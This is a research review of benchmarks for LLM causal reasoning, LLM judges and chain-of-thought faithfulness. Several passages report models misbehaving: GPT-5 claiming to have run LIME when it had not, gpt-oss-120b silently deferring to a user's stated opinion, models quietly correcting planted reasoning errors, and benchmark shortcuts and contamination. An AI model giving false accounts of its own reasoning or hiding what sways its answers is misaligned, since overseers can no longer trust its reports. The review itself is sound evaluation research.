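The graph is the first possible source of error in WhatIfBench. In three human audits, people accepted 89–92% of the extracted links and 93–95% of the causal relations. The GPT-5.4 judge passed only 54–66% of the causal links on average, depending on the model. Its instructions are to answer "no" by default and to reject any link that the text leaves implicit, which may explain much of this gap. A Process Metric of 66 therefore does not mean that a third of the reasoning is wrong. When people scored the answers, their final scores correlated at 0.83 with PRISM's and 0.94 with each other's.

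GPT-5.4 might also favour another OpenAI model, so the researchers repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, with GPT-5.5 first at 65.06, and no score changed by more than 1.57 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 1.21 points to 0.09, so the order of those two is uncertain.

Agreement between two model judges is also limited evidence that people would agree with them. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared model judges with human raters on questions and answers in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreement between models and people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement between people. On a criterion with checkable requirements, it was 88% as high. Two judges may therefore rank models identically because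 they share a preference that people do not.

Making the rubric clearer may not solve this. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric clauses on which five model judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

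CoBe's judge is Claude Opus 4.7, which is also one of the models under test. It came last of the three leading models, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. Raghavan and colleagues had three experts mark 100 rewrites and compared the majority verdict with the judge's:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 46 | 2 |
| Judge rejects | 21 | 31 |

The judge was much stricter than the experts. It accepted 48 of the 100 rewrites, while they accepted 67. If the judge made errors at the same rate on the three leading models' answers, the models' average score would be about 70% by the experts' standard, instead of 54%. This is a rough estimate, because all the rewrites came from one model. Raghavan and colleagues defend some of the judge's stricter verdicts, arguing that the experts missed grammatical errors or lacked specialist knowledge.

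The experts also disagreed with each other, and were unanimous on only 65 of the rewrites. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, the judge averaged 0.46 against individual experts, while pairs of experts averaged 0.52. The judge scored 0.55 against the experts' majority verdict, and Raghavan and colleagues point out that this is higher than the agreement among the experts, which was 0.50 on a similar measure. But a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's opinion, as Mukherjee and colleagues warn.

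### Forty policies with published results

A published study can replace the judge. The benchmark by He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, contains 40 policies and other real-world changes whose effects economists and social scientists have estimated. It divides the findings into three groups:

- 13 are obvious, meaning they match what most people would expect.
- 6 are ambiguous, because there are reasonable arguments for different outcomes.
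- 21 are counter-intuitive. For example, when Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late.

For 26 of the cases, the model must choose whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. The other 14 cases use yes-or-no questions. Four models answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

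| Model | Direction questions | Counter-intuitive direction questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

The scores in the last column make the models look better than they are. They got 98.7% of the yes-or-no questions right, but the correct answer to all 14 is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get 100%. On the direction questions, they averaged 69.3%.

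The main result is that step-by-step prompting, which asks the model to list causal mechanisms and confounding factors before answering, helps less with counter-intuitive findings than with obvious ones. On direction questions, it raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious findings but only 13.8 points, to 83.8%, for counter-intuitive ones. The gain is smaller, according to He, because the reasoning starts from the model's first intuition and only partly overcomes it.

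The wording of the questions suggests another explanation. They ask what would have happened without the policy, so the correct answer is the opposite of the policy's effect. A model that overlooks the "not" will get obvious cases wrong. But in the daycare case, a model could overlook the "not", wrongly assume that fines reduce lateness, and answer "decrease", which is correct. Careful reasoning would then fix errors in the obvious cases but also remove some answers that were correct by luck in the counter-intuitive ones. Asking some questions directly about the policy's effect would help distinguish the two explanations.

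On the direction questions, models were about as accurate for counter-intuitive findings (69%) as for obvious ones (68.2%), and somewhat more accurate for ambiguous ones (72.9%). Differences between individual cases account for 67% of the variance that remains after the paper's statistical model adjusts for these three categories. The paper cites this figure as evidence that intuitiveness is the dominant factor, but it shows only that accuracy depends on the individual case.

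Changing the prompt also had a large effect. Suggesting that analysts saw no effect from the policy reduced accuracy on direction questions from 72% to 34.2%. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician reduced accuracy to 53.3%, often because the model answered "no significant change", which was never correct on these questions.

The categories are partly a matter of judgement. After He had assigned them, three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the outcomes without seeing the answers. They got 63–65% right and agreed only moderately often. Measuring intuitiveness by their success rate gave similar results. Some of the findings are disputed, including that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime. *EconCausal* (2025), a similar benchmark, has an answer option for effects that vary between groups or analyses.

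### InterveneBench: designing the study

Predicting a direction takes one word. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, ask how a researcher could find out what a policy did. They drew on 744 published studies. For each one, the model sees the policy's name, aim, place and dates, along with a description of the data. It must choose one of five methods:

- Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.
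- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off.
- Instrumental variables use something that affects the outcome only through the policy, like the irrigation subsidy in CausalDS.
- Synthetic control combines several unaffected places into one comparison.
- Propensity score matching pairs treated cases with similar untreated ones.

The model also has to specify the variables and the groups to compare, and predict the effect. One study tested whether a first diagnosis of high blood pressure changes what people eat. It compared people just above the diagnostic threshold of 140 with people just below it, who were similar but undiagnosed.

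Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's design with the published one and awards up to 45 points. The table shows the share of points GPT-5.1 earned on the main test, which covers 74 studies published in 2025, and on the 670 older studies.

| Part of the design | Points | 2025 studies | Older studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 10 | 49.3% | 52.9% |
| Variable that measures the policy | 10 | 65.6% | 82.8% |
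| Treatment and control groups | 10 | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| Other factors to control for | 5 | 65.2% | 94.2% |
| Outcome variable | 5 | 65.8% | 92.4% |
| Reasons for the method | 2 | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| Predicted effect and explanation | 3 | 51.7% | 78.0% |
| **Total** | **45** | **57.8%** | **74.6%** |

GPT-5.1 had the highest total score of the 12 models on the 2025 studies, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 54.4%. Kimi-K2 was last with 41.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on choosing the method, at 54.1%. But 42 of the 74 studies use difference-in-differences, so always choosing that method would score 56.8%, more than any model.

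Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system in which several agents propose a design, try it on invented data and criticise it. STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's total to 66.5%. Generating six answers and choosing the best used a similar amount of computation and reached 62.0%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how well STRIDES chooses methods with GPT-5.1. The main results give 51.5%, but a breakdown by method shows 52 correct choices out of 74, or 70%.

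A sound design can get a low score, because several methods may suit the same policy. In that breakdown, the system chose instrumental variables for 8 of the 42 difference-in-differences studies, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some policies could be studied with either method. The grader still gives no points for a method that differs from the published one, or for the reasons for choosing it.

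To check the answer key, four experts reviewed the extracted designs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also extracted the designs separately and agreed on 83–96% of entries, depending on the field. Changing the rubric's weights left most rankings similar, although Gemini 2.5 Pro with STRIDES fell four places. The grader's scores were stable when experts reworded the published designs, but this test covered only about four designs, or 5% of the 2025 studies.

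### Predicting a result or remembering it

A model's training data may include the study that supplies the answer. This is probably true of all 40 cases in the policy benchmark, because they are prominent. The paper checks for memorisation by comparing accuracy with the number of citations, and finds no relationship (p = 0.84). This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised all 40 findings could also show no relationship, and a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest one. The benchmark has no recent cases for comparison.

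On InterveneBench, GPT-5.1's total was 17 points lower on the 2025 studies than on the older ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. The table fits this explanation, since the score for choice of method hardly changed while the scores for details such as control variables fell sharply. Even the 2025 studies may not be completely new to the models, because researchers often circulate drafts before publication.

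A different check is to hide the intervention. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, collected results from 7,207 clinical trials and asked language models to predict the difference between the treatment group and the comparison group. Each model made one prediction from the full description of the trial and another with the treatment removed. If the two are equally accurate, the model is predicting from what trials of that kind usually find. Koyun's measure, interventional skill, is:

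1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with it hidden)

On a scale where predicting the average result for every trial gives an error of 100, Claude Sonnet 5's error was about 54 with the treatment hidden and 43 with it shown, so its interventional skill was 1 − 43/54, or 0.20. Most of its improvement over predicting the average therefore did not depend on being told the treatment. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B each had a skill of 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero.

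Claude Sonnet 5 did respond to the treatment. When Koyun swapped the two groups, the predicted difference changed sign in 86% of cases. The measure may also understate what a model knows about a treatment, because the rest of the description gives clues about it. With the treatment hidden, a language model still identified the drug class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

The models may still have been remembering trial results, since naming the drug could also help a model recall them. Koyun tested Llama on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's skill on these comparisons was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12. That range includes both zero and Llama's overall score of 0.08, so the test doesn't show whether Llama was remembering results.

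## Changing the model's own reasoning and testing its account of itself

Koyun's clinical-trial test hides part of the input to see whether a model's prediction depends on it. Researchers test the reasoning a model writes before it answers in a similar way, by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. They also ask a model what change to a question would have led it to a different answer, then make that change to see whether the answer changes. Both kinds of test concern faithfulness, because they compare what a model writes about its answer with what changes the answer.

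### RFEval: planting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, February 2026) presents a test with 7,186 items in seven areas, including mathematics, code, logic and law. Each item pairs an existing question with a flawed argument that OpenAI's o3 wrote for a wrong answer. The model being tested answers each question twice. In the baseline run, it reasons as usual. In the other, the tester puts the flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the argument itself.

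o3 then reads both outputs and decides which answer each part supports. Han and colleagues call this the part's "stance". An output is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Stance consistency:** each part has the same stance as the part before it, or else names the flaw that made the model change course. This applies to both runs, and in the altered run it includes the step from the planted argument to the model's own reasoning.
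- **Causal influence:** the stance of the model's reasoning or of its answer differs between the two runs.

The test leaves out items where the planted argument supports the conclusion the model had already reached. On average, 73% of the items remain.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. In the baseline run, the model correctly answers 11:05. The planted argument wrongly converts 85 minutes to 1 hour and 15 minutes, which gives an arrival time of 10:55. The table shows possible outcomes.

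| What the model does after the planted argument | Answer | Consistent? | Influenced? | Faithful by the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | 10:55 | yes | yes | yes |
| Points out the error and recalculates | 11:05 | yes | no | no |
| Works out the right time without mentioning the error | 11:05 | no | no | no |
| Accepts 10:55 in its reasoning, then gives another answer without explanation | 11:05 | no | yes | no |
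| Points out the error, then makes a new one | 11:15 | yes | yes | yes |

The third and fourth rows are silent corrections, which Han and colleagues count as unfaithful. The second row is an open self-correction, which their examples present as faithful. But their formula marks it as unfaithful, because the model's reasoning and answer both end up the same as in the baseline run. An open correction counts as faithful under the formula only if it leads to a different result from the baseline, as in the last row.

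If both outputs are consistent and the item fails only on causal influence, the model must have openly rejected the planted argument. Its new reasoning takes a different stance from the argument, which counts as consistent only if the model named the flaw.

### RFEval scores by model and task

Han and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models and found that 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs for six of the models.

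| Model | Code | Mathematics | Logic | Law | All seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 47.9 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 26.5 | 44.9 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 29.0 | 32.6 | 70.8 | 91.0 | 64.2 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 21.2 | 7.1 | 62.8 | 85.8 | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.0 | 16.1 | 8.6 | 39.6 | 27.5 |
| Magistral Small | 12.3 | 7.0 | 26.6 | 45.4 | 26.1 |
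| All 12 models | 24.2 | 28.1 | 58.3 | 70.2 | 50.3 |

Larger models were not always more faithful. The score rose from 42.0% to 73.3% between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% between the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss. Han and colleagues also found no significant correlation between accuracy and faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

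The models usually failed by being inconsistent after the planted argument. The gpt-oss models tended to drop the argument's conclusion immediately without naming a flaw, while the DeepSeek-R1 models more often accepted it in their reasoning but departed from it later.

In code and mathematics, however, Han and colleagues attribute more than half of the failures to a lack of causal influence, and for Magistral Small the figure is 75%. Many of these may be open corrections, but the published breakdown does not separate those from silent corrections, which can fail both conditions. Low scores in mathematics may therefore be partly due to models noticing mistakes. Some of the planted arguments may also have been easy to reject. Graduate students reviewed ten arguments from each area, with two reviewers per argument. All 20 verdicts were favourable in law, compared with 15 in mathematics and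 13 in code.

Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without checking that the reasoning supports them. But the same problem applies here, because a model that learns to catch and announce more errors would also score lower by their formula.

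The main results exclude models whose companies don't let users edit the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested two of these models by putting the planted argument in an earlier message and asking the model to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticised it, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. GPT-5.1 met the causal-influence condition in 97% of items, but a model that rejects the argument and returns to its original answer should fail that condition.

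### How often models recover from altered reasoning

Two other studies from early 2026 altered reasoning for a different purpose, which was to see whether models still reach the right answer.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started from reasoning that each model had written itself. They tested nine open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut the reasoning off at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven alterations:

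- continuing with a correct step from another model
- paraphrasing all the reasoning so far
- inserting random characters
- inserting an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical fact
- inserting the start of some reasoning about another topic

The model then continued eight times from the altered text. Von Recum and colleagues counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct. By this measure, most models recovered from nearly all the alterations. The smallest model did worst, and early alterations hurt performance more than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, with time to reason between them.

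Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued altered reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was robust on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, little better than the 65.3% it achieved with its own.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models on GSM8K problems. They gave each model the first part of a written solution, either intact or altered, and asked the model to finish it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each version for three of the five alterations. The last of these adds a statement that the problem's author believes a false equation.

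| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed units | Author's false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 | 99 → 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 | 98 → 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 | 98 → 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 | 97 → 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 73 |
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 86 → 79 |
| All 13 models | 96 → 78 | 95 → 86 | 96 → 94 |

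The other two alterations did little harm. Leaving out steps lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it by 0.4. Each score comes from only 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The losses from changed units may be exaggerated. Many questions do not specify a unit, so a model may get no credit for a correct answer given in seconds instead of minutes.

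Small models coped much worse with a wrong calculation in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study than in von Recum and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the latter tested only models trained to reason at length, on problems that all of them could already solve. Those models were also continuing their own work, rather than finishing someone else's as in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study.

### The role of doubt

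Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often wrote something like "Wait" just after an alteration. They used a language model to classify the 20 sentences after each alteration and found that expressions of doubt rose sharply, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. In unaltered reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed most of the hesitation, leaving doubt in about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, although it added no errors.

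Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt helps by adding the word "Wait" after each alteration in the logic problems. This raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration came early and introduced another topic. For the other early alterations, the gain was about 3 points or less. Doubt therefore seems to help most when a model has lost track of the question.

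Recovering from a change to its reasoning can take a model a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer than the original, while inserting a wrong step made it 16% longer. Paraphrasing made it 44% shorter. A tester who reports only accuracy would miss these differences in length.

### When robustness looks like unfaithfulness

A model that gets the right answer despite an error planted in its reasoning passes a robustness test but may fail a faithfulness test, because changing its reasoning did not change its answer. Three of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples show this conflict.

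In one problem, the planted line gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. It was not robust to the error, but its answer followed from the text. In another problem, the planted line gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, corrected it to 33 and got the right total. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes, then used 33 and reached the same total, but it never mentioned the 89.

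*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes these last two cases by whether the model identifies the error, calling the recovery faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't. This is easy to check, but it can misclassify recoveries in both directions. Mistral Large wrote out the correct subtraction, and its answer may well have depended on that line. Conversely, a model might already have an answer and mention the error only because it conflicts with that answer.

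There are two possible explanations for any recovery. The model may have written a correction and based its answer on it, or it may have found the answer without relying on the written steps. Forcing it to answer before it can write anything more would help separate them. In the train example, the results might look like this:

| Where the tester demands an answer | If the answer depends on the written steps | If it does not |
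|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the planted error | 10:55 | 11:05 |
| After the model writes "1 hour and 25 minutes" and the tester changes it to "1 hour and 35 minutes" | 11:15 | 11:05 |

An immediate answer of 11:05 would show that the model can solve the problem without writing out the steps, but not that it always does so. Models are likely to be able to do this with easy problems, so harder ones make a better test.

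Another solution is to change something that the model cannot check. Suppose the question leaves out the journey time and the model has to look it up, so the 85 minutes appears only in its reasoning. If the tester changes this to 95, nothing in the question contradicts it, so even a model that is good at catching errors should answer 11:15. If it still answers 11:05, its answer did not come from the figure in its reasoning.

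In the models that von Recum and colleagues tested, paraphrasing the written reasoning lowered accuracy and adding "Wait" helped. These results suggest that, at least in these models, the answers depend on the written text.

It is also unclear how often models silently correct errors that nobody planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for silent correction in unaltered reasoning and found only cases that probably involved questions the models had seen in training. A high rate of silent correction on RFEval may therefore reflect how models handle somebody else's argument more than how they normally reason.

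### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A tester can also ask the model for a counterfactual about itself. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this in three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The tester names a different answer and asks the model to revise the question so that it would give that answer.
3. The model answers the revised question.

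The explanation is valid if the model's last answer matches the one the tester named. Checking this requires no outside answer key, because the claim is about what the model itself would do.

One problem from GSM8K describes a box of sweets. Jelly beans bring its weight to 2 pounds, brownies triple the weight, more jelly beans add 2 pounds, and gummy worms double the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked, since (3.5 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 25.

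Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Most models could produce a revised question almost every time, and on most datasets the revision usually led to the intended answer. On GSM8K, though, most models' revisions did so less than 10% of the time.

The low figure for mathematics partly reflects the difficulty of the arithmetic. The model has to work backwards from an arbitrary target and is told to answer without writing out any working, so it could fail even if it understood its own behaviour well.

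Leaving the earlier steps in the conversation also changed the results a lot. In one dataset, the task is to predict whether a person described in census data earns more than $50,000 a year. Llama 3.3 70B's revisions were valid 67% of the time when it was given only the revised description, but 99% when it was also given the earlier steps. Those steps include the intended answer, so the model may have just copied it. Double counterfactual consistency carries the same risk, and the remedy is to ask the last question in a new conversation.

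Validity is also too easy to achieve if the model can change any amount of the text. A model that rejects a loan application could rewrite it to describe a millionaire, which would probably change the decision but reveal little about the reason for it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether the changes are minimal as well as valid. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that in the valid revisions of the census descriptions, Llama 3.3 70B changed about 9% of the text and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model changed 32%.

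### Self-explanations compared with systematic testing

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared asking a model to explain its decisions with testing it systematically. The task was entity matching, or deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, a model that decides that records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 describe different cameras should be able to explain that changing "D850" to "D750" would reverse its decision.

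Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B were tested on ten datasets. When the models proposed changes to whole fields, such as a product's name, 63% to 81% of the changes reversed the decision, depending on the model and the prompt. Methods that search for a change by querying the model repeatedly succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.

One of these methods, CERTA, always succeeded because it copies values from another record until the model's decision changes, and so checks each explanation before returning it. A tester who needs to know what would change a decision should therefore not rely on the model's own account. CERTA requires many extra queries, but Teofili and colleagues reduced them by up to a factor of ten by searching only the parts of the records that the model had identified as important.

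They also asked the models how they had arrived at their explanations, collecting 20 replies from each:

- Claude consistently described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed, and stated that it had not run a formal method.
- GPT-5 usually claimed to have used LIME, a method that measures how a model responds to many altered inputs. In several replies, however, it admitted that its numbers were only illustrative.
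- Llama described a different procedure from one record to the next.

None of the models had run such a method. GPT-5's account shows why a model's technical description of its own reasoning is weak evidence, since the model can describe a well-known procedure it did not follow.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Hase and Potts (February 2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made this kind of check part of a model's training. A second language model reads the first model's reasoning on one question and predicts how the first would answer an altered version. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct predictions.

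Many of the altered questions involve a cue, a hint such as the user's opinion or a professor's supposed view. In one example, the user asks whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that they think the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no" with this cue and "yes" without it. Before training, its reasoning gave other grounds for "no". After training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. The observer could then correctly predict that the model would answer "yes" without the cue.

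The method has five steps. The first happens once, and each round of training repeats the other four:

1. Create pairs of questions, for example one with a cue and one without.
2. Have the model answer both.
3. Show the observer the reasoning and answer for the first question, and have it predict the answer to the second.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning until the observer gets it right, for up to ten attempts.
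5. Train the model to favour reasoning that led to correct predictions and avoid reasoning that did not.

The goal is only to make the model's reasoning more honest about cues, so it may continue to defer to them. The model also has to avoid blaming cues that made no difference. Hase and Potts therefore score the observer with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of harmless cues correctly dismissed)

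An observer that always assumes the cue made no difference scores 0, even if it is right about most questions.

Across four datasets covering logic, ethics and law, training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, the observer detected 87% of real influences after training, up from 12%, and wrongly identified the cue as an influence less than 3% of the time. The observer did not improve when it saw only the model's answers, so the gains came from the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the questions usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

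Hase and Potts asked Qwen3-235B to reason faithfully and even described the test to it, but training beat the best of these prompts by 25 points. For gpt-oss-120b, training beat the best reasoning-effort setting by 35 points, and reasoning for longer did not reliably help. The models also improved on types of cue that were not in the training data, which makes it less likely that they had only memorised what to say about a few cues.

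The method helped much less with ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least common item instead of the most common. It raised the observer's accuracy on these by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. The method brought no improvement on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

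Cues against an answer, such as a fake comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect, were also difficult. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts note that earlier language models also handled negation badly. Training on cues did not improve results on ordinary variations, so a model that has learned to report deferring to a professor may still give a misleading account of what else affects its answers.

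## Checking a test before trusting its scores

With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 answers 94.7% of CLadder questions correctly but only 50.3% of CounterBench questions, although the two tests state their causal rules in similar language. At least one of these scores is probably a poor guide to how well the model reasons about causes. Clarke and colleagues suspected the CLadder score, and in October 2026 they published checks on CLadder that testers could repeat on other benchmarks. Most measure how well a solver can do without the reasoning the test should require.

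### Train a simple classifier

The cheapest check is to train a program that cannot reason about causes and see how far it gets. Clarke and colleagues used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. For each question, the program received only surface features:

- the length of the question and the number of probabilities in it
- the first, second and last probabilities, their products, and whether the first is larger than the second or the last
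- whether certain words or phrases appear, such as "increase", "less likely" and "instead of"

None of these features describes the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues tested the program on each tenth of their 9,866 questions after training it on the other nine tenths. It got 86.8% right, more than GPT-5.5 (81.4%) or GPT-5.6 Sol (84.4%) with reasoning off.

Questions about the average treatment effect show how this is possible. Suppose the alarm rings on 42% of mornings when the husband has not set it and 52% of mornings when he has. The question is whether making him set it would increase the chance of ringing. A solver can answer without thinking about causes:

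1. Check whether the second number is larger than the first.
2. Check whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease".
3. Answer "yes" if the numbers move in the direction of that word, and "no" otherwise.

The rule is valid in this story because nothing affects both the husband's decision and the ringing. But Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two numbers gives the right answer to nearly all questions of this form, including some with up to seven probabilities. Questions about the effect of treatment on the treated show a very similar pattern.

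The rule would fail on Bareinboim and colleagues' invented drug, which looks good in the records but would lower survival if everyone took it. A test with many such reversals would expose a solver that only compares two numbers, but CLadder evidently has few of them.

The yes-or-no format also makes it easier to answer correctly with a simple rule. In CLadder's question about colleges and salaries, a solver who notices only that high salaries are more common near a college will get the right answer without calculating the effect of a degree. Asking for the size of the effect would make it harder to answer correctly this way.

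Clarke and colleagues also found patterns in the code that generates the questions. For collider bias, the answer is always "no" to "does X affect Y" and always "yes" to "does X not affect Y", whatever correlation the prompt gives. In each story with meaningful names, the causes have effects in a consistent direction in the easy variant and in the reverse direction in the hard variant, so a model can often predict the answer just by recognising the story.

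In an earlier study, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in 19 benchmarks, including CLadder. They used a different kind of classifier, logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. Their features were mainly single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On nine of the benchmarks, the predictions agreed detectably with the answer key (a Cohen's kappa above 0.2, or an accuracy above 60% on a balanced yes-or-no test). According to Clarke and colleagues, the study found CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts.

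The two findings are compatible because word counts do not show which of two numbers is larger. Even with that information, logistic regression would do poorly on the treatment-effect rule. Neither the word "increase" nor a rising pair of numbers makes "yes" more likely by itself. The answer depends on whether they match, just as the staircase lamp depends on whether its switches differ, and adding a separate weight for each cannot represent that. A low score from one classifier therefore rules out only the shortcuts that classifier can learn.

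### Fresh questions from a public generator

CLadder's program can generate new questions for every test, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but it may have learned the patterns the program uses to write them.

To see how quickly training on published questions can raise scores, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CLadder's questions and tested them on new ones. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 training examples and above 94% after 16,000. The training counted only the final answer, so the models did not have to learn to write out any reasoning.

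Clarke and colleagues think that commercial models have probably seen CLadder data too. Since 2023, other papers have cited CLadder more than 380 times, and its data has been used in over 20 evaluations and copied into many public repositories. Newer models also score higher, which could be due to contamination or better reasoning, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models to find out which.

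Clarke and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this problem. A test builder could make a generator realistic enough that its only patterns also hold in the real world, although they think this is unlikely to work. The builder could instead keep the generator and all its questions private. If neither is practical, a tester can report the score of a simple model trained on the public data as a baseline. For CLadder, that would raise the baseline for language models from 50% to 86.8%.

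### Delete what the reasoning needs

Another check is to delete parts of the questions and measure how much accuracy falls. Each CLadder question opens with background conditions and a description of the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues deleted each part separately, then both together, and tested five leading models on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

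This result is weaker evidence that the models ignore the causal graph than it appears, because many of the questions can be answered without the graph. Questions at the level of association depend only on observed probabilities, and those about marginal distributions and correlations alone make up 24% of the set. In other questions, the variable names reveal the causal relationships, such as that setting an alarm makes it ring. Repeating the deletion on questions with nonsense words would remove those clues.

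Next, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, so that the solver could no longer calculate the answer. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Again, 50% is too low an expectation. Questions about backdoor adjustment and collider bias don't require any numbers, and deterministic counterfactuals use rules instead of probabilities. Together these make up 15% of the set, so a solver that answered all of them correctly and guessed the rest would score about 57%. General knowledge could account for some of the remainder, because the story often suggests the direction of the effect.

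A more basic problem with this check is that a question without its numbers has no calculable answer, but the solver still has to choose "yes" or "no". Even a person who knew how to do the calculation would have to guess, and an educated guess from the story would often be right. A model may therefore handle an unsolvable question differently from a solvable one.

With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 did as well on the original hard variant, where the numbers mostly contradict what the story suggests, as on the original easy one. It would have done much worse on the hard variant if it had relied on the story when the numbers were present. However, it could still have used the two-number rule, which works in either direction.

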